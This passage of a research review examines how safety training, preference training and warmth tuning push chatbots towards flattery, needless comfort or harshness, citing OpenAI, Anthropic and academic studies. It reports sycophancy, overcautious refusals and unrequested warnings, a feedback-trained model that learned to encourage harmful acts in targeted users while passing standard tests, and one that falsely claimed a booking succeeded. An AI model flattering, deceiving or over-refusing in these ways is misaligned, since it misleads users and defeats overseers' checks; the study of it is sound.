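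Safety training is a plausible source of the habit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described an update to GPT-5 that trained it to recognise distress, calm people down and direct them to help. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal replies. In one sample conversation, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model offers grounding exercises, including slow breaths, and adds that the feeling does not mean they are "crazy". The reply is sensible for this user, but if it carried over to someone asking about dating, it would sound much like the replies people complained about.

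Mistakes of this kind are likely because the people the training is meant for are so rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose (these rates are invented) that the model gives soothing replies to 95% of those messages and, by mistake, to 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would send 95 soothing replies to people with such signs and about 10,000 to people without them. Some of the second group would be upset for other reasons and welcome the comfort, but many would be calm and could find it annoying.

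The tests OpenAI published with the update could not have caught this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the August and October versions of the model on deliberately difficult conversations:

| Share of replies within policy | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm (intent) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
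| Sexual or exploitative content | 78.5% | 91.0% |

These are large gains, but the graders only checked whether a reply broke OpenAI's rules. Telling a calm person to breathe breaks no rule, so a model that did so constantly could have scored just as well. The addendum doesn't measure flattery, warmth or needless comfort. Scores also rose in most categories unrelated to distress, such as harassment and personal data. The training on distress may have improved these scores too, or the update may have included training on those topics.

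The link between the October update and the later complaints is still an inference. GPT-5.2 was a later model with further training, and the people who rated its replies may have preferred sympathetic openings. Outside researchers could help settle this by sending the same few hundred neutral questions to each version and counting the replies that comfort the user.

GPT-5.3 Instant, which offers less reassurance than GPT-5.2, did better on some safety tests and worse on others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), it improved in simulated conversations about emotional reliance (99.2% of replies within policy, up from 95.2%) but did worse on self-harm (89.5%, down from 92.3%) and sexual content (86.6%, down from 92.6%). OpenAI reported no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and said that ChatGPT had other safeguards against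 sexual content. The model changed in many ways at once, so the card cannot show whether the new tone caused any of these shifts.

### Reminders in long Claude conversations

In 2025, Claude users complained of harsher behaviour, and the suspected cause was hidden instructions. Claude can lose track of its instructions in a long conversation, so Anthropic sometimes adds reminders to the end of the user's message. The company disclosed this on its *System prompts* page, where it publishes the standing instructions for its apps. Those instructions also tell Claude to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, and to voice any concerns openly, without sugar-coating them or being infantilising.

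Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from encouraging delusions. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at the company, explained that long conversations can drift into absurdity without the chatbot detecting it. Anthropic therefore wanted Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern about grandiose ideas or shifts in mood, according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025).

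UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem* accused the reminders of making Claude cold and suspicious by instructing it to look for flaws in people's thinking and scan them for symptoms of mental illness. Users could see the reminders in Claude's displayed reasoning, which the article compared to hearing a restaurant manager tell the waiter to stop being friendly. This is one critic's opinion, and the article's summary of the reminders is hostile. Still, conversation length is a poor sign of delusion, so a reminder triggered by length reaches people who have spent hours on a novel or a spreadsheet as well as those who mistakenly believe they have discovered new physics.

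This case is easier to study than the ChatGPT one in one respect. The reminder is a piece of text, so researchers can run the same long conversation with and without it and compare the replies. If the reminder caused the change, removing it should restore the old manner at once. Undoing a trained behavior takes more training, which may have its own side effects.

Training can also make a chatbot too critical. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to emphasize pushing back against users, and found in testing that this could sometimes feel excessive. It then reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. When the models took over real older conversations in which Claude might have been flattering the user, Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic's account is better evidence of overcorrection than users' complaints, because the company knew what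 it had changed and noticed the effect itself.

The origin of later complaints is less clear. Android Authority described newer Claude models as pushy and opinionated, and pointed to similar threads on Reddit. Noqta (2026) reported that Claude had been telling people to drink water or get some sleep, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning, and blamed the wellbeing instructions and the reminders. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the habit "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. This suggests that the cause lies in training, since the company could change an instruction without waiting for a new model.

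### Whether safety training adds affection or flattery

The effects described so far are refusals, crude villains, unwanted comfort and suspicion, not declarations of love. If a company trains a model to refuse explicit scenes, the simplest prediction is that it will also refuse kisses and endearments, which share vocabulary with those scenes, and that the captain will become colder.

In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), Rath, Armstrong and Gorman found a similar overlap between unhealthy attachment and flattery. They had Claude write 30 conversations: ten in which the user formed a parasocial relationship (a one-sided attachment) with the chatbot, ten in which the chatbot flattered the user but no such attachment formed, and ten with neither. Claude then judged each conversation five times after every message. When blocking required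 all five votes, the system made no mistakes. When it required a majority, the system wrongly blocked six of the ten flattering conversations, and when one vote was enough, it blocked nine of them and three of the ordinary ones. The researchers could avoid these errors by changing the filter's voting threshold. But if a company used the one-vote version to decide which replies a model should learn to avoid, the model would probably also learn to flatter less.

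Safety training could still add affection if the replies it teaches are affectionate. In OpenAI's example for emotional reliance, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model replies that it is glad they enjoy talking with it, then encourages them to seek out other people. A model trained on such replies might start expressing gladness in a wider range of conversations than those in which it encourages human contact. Similarly, a companion app that trained its characters to answer sexual advances with tender words might make them tender in every scene. This is speculation, but it is a reason to examine the replies a company taught its model to give instead, as well as what it banned.

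In a proper experiment, researchers would give one copy of a model safety training and another copy the same amount of training on neutral examples, then count flattery and endearments in both copies' replies to the same harmless messages. OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison of GPT-5 in August and October but did not measure either behaviour. Anthropic measured sycophancy, and its 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1. This shows that a company can make its models safer on self-harm and less flattering over the same period. But the models differ in far more than their safety training, and Anthropic was deliberately reducing sycophancy, so the result does not isolate the effect of safety training.

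### Training that spreads less

One group of remedies changes the training examples. As the scene with the rope showed, a harmless example close to a harmful one teaches the model which cue matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* proposes a method that accounts for harmless cues during safety training, and reports a better balance than earlier methods between resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) and answering harmless requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* describes DCR, a method that adds a stage before safety training to sharpen the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. For a companion app, this would mean collecting many scenes with sword fights, quarrels and chaste embraces for the model to continue normally. The app's developers have a good source of examples because they know which scenes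 their filter wrongly interrupts.

SCANS, another method in the same survey, makes refusals more or less likely by adjusting the model's internal activity while it replies, in the layers that matter most for safety. Developers can change the strength of the adjustment later without retraining the model.

Other remedies change the reply the model learns to give. A model that can only answer fully or refuse has no good reply to a request that is mostly harmless but partly dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains the company's alternative, safe completion, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest with care. If a user wants the captain to poison a rival, the model could write the dinner, the toast and the collapse, but leave out the poison's name and dose. The story then continues with the captain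 in character, which a flat refusal would prevent.

A partial answer can still be overcautious. When a user asked GPT-5.2 Instant for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, it agreed to explain the physics but declined to help with hitting a real target, because accurate calculations might make a weapon more effective. It listed versions of the request that it treated as safe, such as a story or made-up numbers, and asked whether this was for a game or for real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant just asked for the arrow's weight and the distance. A test that counts refusals could record both replies as answers. As companies replace refusals with partial answers, over-refusal rates may fall faster than users' irritation, so researchers will also need to measure how much of each reply consists of warnings.

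OpenAI has also tried to give the model more evidence about which users need caution. In May 2026, it described short notes about serious warning signs in earlier conversations, which the model can consult when relevant. This work improved appropriate replies in difficult simulated cases by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. To check for side effects, the company compared replies in everyday chats with and without the notes and found no meaningful difference in which ones users preferred. This kind of check should detect needless warnings, which people dislike, but it is less suited to detecting flattery because people often prefer flattering replies.

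## How ratings and preference training reward flattery

Companies train chatbots on people's ratings, so if raters tend to favour flattery, the model can learn to flatter without being told to. The raters may not notice what they are rewarding. Experiments and one company's admission support this explanation, which has better evidence than the link users draw between filters and affection. Safety training can add to the effect of ratings, because penalising harsh replies can push the model further towards the replies raters like.

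### From a rating to a changed model

Take the man who quit his job and hasn't told his wife. A rater (a paid worker, the man himself or another language model) compares a reply that calls the decision brave with one that suggests telling her tonight. The reward model learns to predict such choices, usually with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

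Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time, while a reply whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time. The reward model also scores replies that nobody has rated. If raters often chose praise, the reward model may give points for praise even when the user has done nothing to deserve it.

A training program then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Left unchecked, this could turn the chatbot into something that produces strange text with high scores. The company therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the program looks for the highest value of

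average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies the new model gives, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if nothing has changed. The best possible solution is

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

The old probability is the chance that the starting model gives a certain reply to a certain message, and the new probability is the chance after training. The reward is the score of that reply, and e is about 2.718. Z is the sum of old probability × e^(reward/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. When β is small, the penalty is weak and a small difference in reward changes the chatbot a lot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same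 formula with β inverted, so its β of 2 is 0.5 here. Real training only approximates this solution.

### Approval and safety in one example

Suppose the starting model answers the man who quit his job with flattery 20% of the time, candour 50% and bluntness 30% (all the numbers here are invented). A blunt reply might be, "That was stupid, and hiding it is worse." With β = 0.5, one point of reward multiplies a reply's weight by e², or about 7.4, and a one-point penalty multiplies it by about 0.14.

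If raters' approval gives flattery one extra point, its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48. The other replies still weigh 0.8 in total, so flattery's share rises to 1.48 / 2.28, or 65%. If the company instead takes one point off blunt replies because they might hurt somebody in distress, flattery's share rises to only 27%.

| Kind of reply | Before training | Approval reward for flattery | Safety penalty on bluntness | Both |
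|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 20% | 65% | 27% | 73% |
| Candid | 50% | 22% | 68% | 25% |
| Blunt | 30% | 13% | 5% | 2% |

The safety penalty makes blunt replies less common but, like a filter, leaves the ratio of flattering to candid replies unchanged. Most of the share that blunt replies lose goes to candid replies if there is no approval reward, but about three-quarters of it goes to flattery if there is one. The approval reward accounts for most of the rise in flattery from 20% to 73%, and the penalty adds seven or eight percentage points. Even a very large penalty cannot by itself raise flattery above 29%, the share it would have if a filter blocked every blunt reply.

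That limit holds only if the penalty applies only to blunt replies. If the reward model mistakes candour for harshness and also takes half a point off candid replies, flattery reaches 47% with the safety penalties alone and 87% with the approval reward added. In this example, that small error increases flattery more than an unlimited penalty on blunt replies does.

The drift penalty keeps flattery from taking over completely. A model that always flattered would earn the full point of approval but lose 0.8 to the penalty, for a total just under 0.2. The untrained model scores 0.2 because it flatters a fifth of the time, while the mixture with 65% flattery scores 0.41.

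### Whether raters favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were the first to try to trace flattery to the ratings in detail. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which judged a poem or an argument more favourably if users said they liked it or had written it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five models are now old, but the second half of the study concerns the people who rate replies.

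GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of replies from a set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic. The labels covered 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful, empathetic or in line with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

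A weak preference for flattery among raters can still have a large effect if the company trains hard on it, which here means using a low β. A preference of 56% to 44% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. In the example, that gap would raise flattery from 20% to 29% with β = 0.5, and to 74% with β = 0.1.

But raters may prefer agreeable replies because the user is right, rather than because they like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to separate these two reasons. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was sound and how far each reply endorsed it, in three sets of human comparisons. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

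| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters for HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, favoured agreement far less when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter than when the user was right about a fact. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, however, where the voters are users of an open website, they favoured agreement most strongly when it was unwarranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human ratings do not generally teach models to flatter, but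 that particular mixtures of users, questions and rating instructions can. A companion app that trains on its users' votes on replies about their own lives probably has a mixture closer to Chatbot Arena's than to Community Alignment's.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored persuasive replies that endorsed the misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsements, but they still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers picked each endorsement from 4,096 drafts to make it unusually convincing, so these rates overstate the problem in ordinary training. Still, a reward model that scores short corrections too low would make something like the half-point error in the example.

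### When training makes flattery worse

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when this kind of training increases agreement with a user's false belief. They divide the starting model's possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it, then average e^(reward/β) over each group. Training increases agreement if the agreeing group has the higher average, and reduces it if the correcting group does. When training changes the model only slightly, comparing the average rewards is enough.

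Hard training can reverse the result of gentle training, because the exponential then gives much more weight to a few top-scoring replies. Suppose half the replies agree with the user, and 90% of those score 0 while the other 10%, which are highly flattering, score 3. The other half correct the user, and all score 0.5. The corrections have the higher average score, 0.5 against 0.3, so a company that checked only the averages would expect training to reduce agreement. Gentle training (β = 5) does reduce it slightly, from 50% to 49.5%. Hard training (β = 0.5) raises it to 94%, and nearly all of that is the highly flattering replies.

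The shift also depends on how much the starting model's replies vary. If the model nearly always corrects a certain mistake, training has few agreeing replies to amplify. Training has much more effect where the model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't, as it might on whether a user was right to leave a job.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions, so the models favoured correction on most. When the researchers generated several new replies to each question and kept the top-scoring one, agreement increased on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and decreased on the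 rest. The same training could therefore make a chatbot more honest on one topic and more flattering on another.

This may be why the earlier results were mixed. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's training. Some sycophancy existed before that stage, so ratings were not its only source.

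Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because people tend to reward agreement with their mistaken beliefs. They did not test this. If they are right, companion apps are especially prone to the problem, because their users rate conversations about themselves.

### Kind words in a grading rule

Many companies now use language models as raters, with written rules about what makes a good reply. A company might have its AI rater reward supportiveness to make a chatbot safer for unhappy people. To test what such rules could do, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rules for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded agreement anyway. The one for social harmony favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when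 the user is factually wrong".

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, once with each rule and once with a rule that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a neutral rule. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at six points. The average gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing when training stopped.

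This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a well-meant rule causes flattery. But the effect is small, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to produce it. For 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The harm also came from how the rules defined each value, so a company could presumably avoid some of it by rewarding comfort and endorsement separately.

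A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training. When the same team put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Companion apps often store facts about their users, so if a user notices more flattery over several weeks, the app's memory may be the cause.

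### Training on users' thumbs

Ratings from users cost a company almost nothing, and they come from the people it wants to please. They are also easier for a model to exploit, because its input includes information about the user it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

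The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the scenarios. In one set, users in therapy-like conversations wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to do this. In another set, it learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

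The model learned to give bad advice even when only 2% of users in the therapy conversations rewarded it. It learned to recognise those users from what they had revealed about themselves, and encouraged them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The researchers had described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when they left such descriptions out. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. A company that measured flattery across all its users could also miss this behaviour.

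The researchers then tried to prevent the harmful behaviour with more safety training, but it declined only a little, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data. The models' scores on the standard tests improved, so the chatbot would have looked safer to the company while still encouraging the same people. In these experiments, safety training did not cause the agreement, but it also failed to cancel the reward for it.

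Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios, but not when the chatbot had to book a flight with a faulty tool. When trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the harmful conversations removed, it stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip. The fix for one fault measurably produced another, although the new fault was evasion rather than affection.

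Simulated users may be easier to please than real ones, and Williams and colleagues call some of their scenarios unrealistic. But Replika has described a milder version of the problem in its own app. In *Creating a safe Replika experience*, an undated blog post written after ChatGPT appeared, the company said it used upvotes and downvotes to fine-tune its model. It warned that votes could lead the model to favour "likability over accuracy", and that the model may start agreeing too much if users upvote replies that agree with them.

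Replika admitted that its chatbot might agree even when a user typed "I'm not good enough". The company attributed this to the model's taking such statements at face value, so votes may not have been the cause. Safety training discouraged agreement, using several hundred sample replies written by staff to teach the model to stand up for itself more and not to condone violence. Votes and safety training therefore had opposing effects on Replika's model, and the post gives no measurement of which had more influence.

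### Ranking replies by votes or engagement

A company can use ratings without retraining the chatbot, by showing the user the highest-scoring of several drafts. If 20% of drafts are flattering and those always score highest, the user sees flattery whenever at least one draft contains it. With four drafts, the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With 16 drafts, it is 97%.

In the same post, Replika said it hoped to introduce a tool for ranking answers and an option to regenerate a reply, which would give it more information for training. The post does not show that the ranking tool was ever used.

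Chai, an app with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional people, tried ranking replies on a large scale, using engagement instead of votes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The chatbot was a model further trained on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. A second, smaller model learned from millions of past replies to predict how users would react. The app typically generated four replies and showed the one predicted to get the best reaction.

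In a 30-day experiment with new users, the researchers compared three rankers with no ranker at all:

| What the ranker predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, ranking lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The ranker that prolonged conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so "engagement" covers at least two goals that favor different replies.

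Star ratings were much less useful. A ranker that selected for four-star replies, the top rating, lengthened conversations by only about 1%, within the margin of error. Users gave 84% of rated replies four stars, so the ratings did little to distinguish between good replies. Rankers that selected for at least two or three stars did better, and Irvine and colleagues suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than getting the top rating.

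The experiments show that ranking can change users' behaviour considerably, but nobody measured whether it made the characters more flattering or affectionate. Chai released the conversations behind the ranker, so outside researchers could check whether the replies that kept people talking contained more praise or endearments.

Training a chatbot to prolong conversations will not necessarily make it flattering, and may make it more provocative. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports an experiment with data from BlenderBot, a public research chatbot. Choosing replies that led to longer conversations could make the chatbot controversial or unfriendly, since people will keep arguing with a rude chatbot, at least for a while.

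### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it endorsing harmful statements.

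OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came within days, the company said it had meant to make the default personality more intuitive but had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. This had made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and discussed the training. OpenAI uses several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable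 replies and had probably amplified the shift.

The formula shows how a modest new signal could increase flattery even if no one decides to reward it overall. Suppose the main signal subtracts one point for flattery and users' thumbs ratings add one, with β = 0.5 and 20% flattery before training. With all the weight on the main signal, flattery falls to 3%. If the company moves a fifth of the weight to the thumbs ratings, flattery ends up at 7%, and with equal weights it stays at 20%.

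The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

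Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said that it felt slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users was a particularly poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to the training.

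By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the hidden instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch, and to let volunteers try some models early.

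OpenAI attributed the flattery to user feedback combined with the other changes. It did not mention a stricter filter or a new safety restriction in either explanation. The company had loosened a restraint on flattery, so people who cite the episode as proof that safety tuning makes chatbots gush have it backwards. The details are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no measurements of each change on its own. Restoring the old model removed all the changes at once, so the recovery does not show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

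### Changing what training rewards

The most direct remedy is to take points off replies that agree with a mistake. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the example of the man who quit his job, a one-point penalty on flattery cancels the approval reward. If the company also penalises bluntness, the penalty on flattery must be about 1.2 points, because flattering replies then have fewer competitors. A company that makes its chatbot gentler may therefore need stronger measures against flattery to keep it from increasing.

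The researchers proved this mathematically but did not train a chatbot with the penalty. They cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several replies. Detecting undeserved agreement is the hard part. The automated judge in the Meta study matched human decisions about 92% of the time, which is good enough for comparing models. Training against such a judge is riskier, since the chatbot may learn kinds of flattery the judge misses. In a companion app, there may also be no fact to check, just as nobody knows yet whether the man was right to quit.

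Sharma and colleagues started each conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. They then had the same reward model score the replies. The replies it picked were less sycophantic than those it picked without the added exchange. This suggests that the reward model had learned to distinguish honest replies from flattering ones but gave honesty too little weight by default.

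Other proposals would change when people give their ratings. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using measures such as less regret and progress towards the user's own goals. Users could choose a coach that challenges them, and could overrule its advice. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such outcomes take time to appear and are hard to turn into training signals. An app could ask the man a month later whether he was glad he had quit and how his wife had taken it, but developers would then have to work out which of several hundred replies had contributed to the outcome.

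## Whether warmth can be tuned apart from agreement and harshness

A chatbot can be warm to the man who quit his job and still not flatter him, so a reply can be both kind and honest. Training could still make the two conflict if a model that learns to sound kinder also learns to agree more, or if a model that learns to disagree also becomes harsh. Since 2025, researchers have found both side effects and some ways to reduce them.

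### Training models to sound warmer

The most direct test of warmth is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers sampled 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations from public logs, containing 3,667 replies and spread evenly over factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and everything else. They instructed GPT-4o to make each reply warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, two Llama models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen.

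They checked that the training had worked by using a score that compares how likely a text is to follow phrases like "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow phrases like "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer.

The test questions all had checkable answers. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Before warmth training, the models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test, and they all did worse afterwards.

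| Test | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (500 questions) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (500) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation (125) | 5.4 points |
| Trivia (500) | 4.9 points |

The average rise was 7.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60% from each test's starting level. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and kinds of message, since none of the four averages reaches 10.

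The researchers then added a wrong suggestion to each question, such as a user's belief that London is the capital of France. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such beliefs, and their error rate was 11 percentage points higher. But their error rate was already 6.8 points higher when the user suggested nothing and expressed no emotion, so about three-fifths of the gap has nothing to do with agreeing with the user. Warmth training made the models less accurate in general and also more sycophantic.

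The gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9 when a message expressed sadness. In the paper's illustration, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells them they are right. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, while anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. Many people turn to companion chatbots when they are sad, so the conditions that produced the most errors in the experiment are common on companion apps.

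### Models trained to be cold

Retraining can damage a model regardless of the tone of the new replies. To test whether this explained the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the five models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. This rules out the conversations, or retraining itself, as the cause of the warm models' extra errors.

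Other checks ruled out further explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not simply weakened their safeguards. Their replies were shorter, and short replies contain more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Using hidden instructions to make models warm, without retraining them, had weaker and less consistent effects, but it still lowered Qwen's accuracy by up to 14 points when users held false beliefs.

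The cold models cannot show which part of warmth causes the harm. The researchers trained the warm models to use empathy, informal language, words such as "we" and validating language. Validation is close to agreement, so a model trained on it might learn to confirm people's beliefs as well as to comfort them. The cold replies were also more direct, which may have helped accuracy. Training for sympathy without validation might do less harm, but the experiment did not test this.

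The main tests were about facts, but people more often talk to companion chatbots about quarrels, jobs and loneliness. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that, when giving personal advice, warm models also affirm users more in cases where they should not.

### Turning affection up and down inside a model

Retraining changes many things at once. Steering is a more targeted method. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as its activations. Researchers record these numbers for texts that show a trait and texts that do not, then subtract one average from the other:

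direction = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

They can then add a multiple of that direction while the model writes a reply:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A positive steering strength increases the trait, and a negative one reduces it. The model returns to normal as soon as the researchers stop steering it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated this method for character traits and used it to monitor and adjust sycophancy.

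In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied steering to affection. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. They stress that these directions do not show that the model feels anything.

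The "loving" direction was most active in the flattering parts of replies. In a reply to a user who believed their late grandfather was communicating through flickering lights, the direction was strong while the model called the pattern meaningful, and weakened as the model explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

Steering showed that the link was causal. Turning up "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while turning them down reduced it but made the replies harsher. Turning up "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made the replies harsher but did not reliably reduce sycophancy, because the effect varied with the strength of the steering.

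One test message came from a user who was afraid to paint disasters because their paintings seemed to come true. Without steering, Claude disagreed politely. It asked how many paintings had not come true, proposed a sealed and dated test, and acknowledged the user's fear. With "loving" turned up, it suggested that the user might have "extraordinary intuition" and called it a gift. With "loving" turned down, it made much the same arguments as it had without steering but did not acknowledge the fear. Less affection did not make the reply more honest here, since the unsteered reply was already honest. Turning down "calm" produced a still worse reply, in which Claude swore, said the user was having a breakdown and ordered them to see a psychiatrist.

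Steering the model with "loving" makes it more flattering as affection increases and harsher as affection decreases. This does not show that every kind of training must link these traits in the same way.

Claude's own training is a partial example. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished model with its base version on a message from someone who had stopped talking to most people because they felt only the chatbot really listened. The "loving" and "empathetic" directions were highly active in both versions. But the base version began by saying it was honoured by the user's trust, whereas the finished model said directly that it was concerned. Training changed what the model told the user without removing the activity associated with affection. It also made "gloomy" and "weary" more active and "elated" less so, which might strike some users as cold, though the researchers did not ask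 any users.

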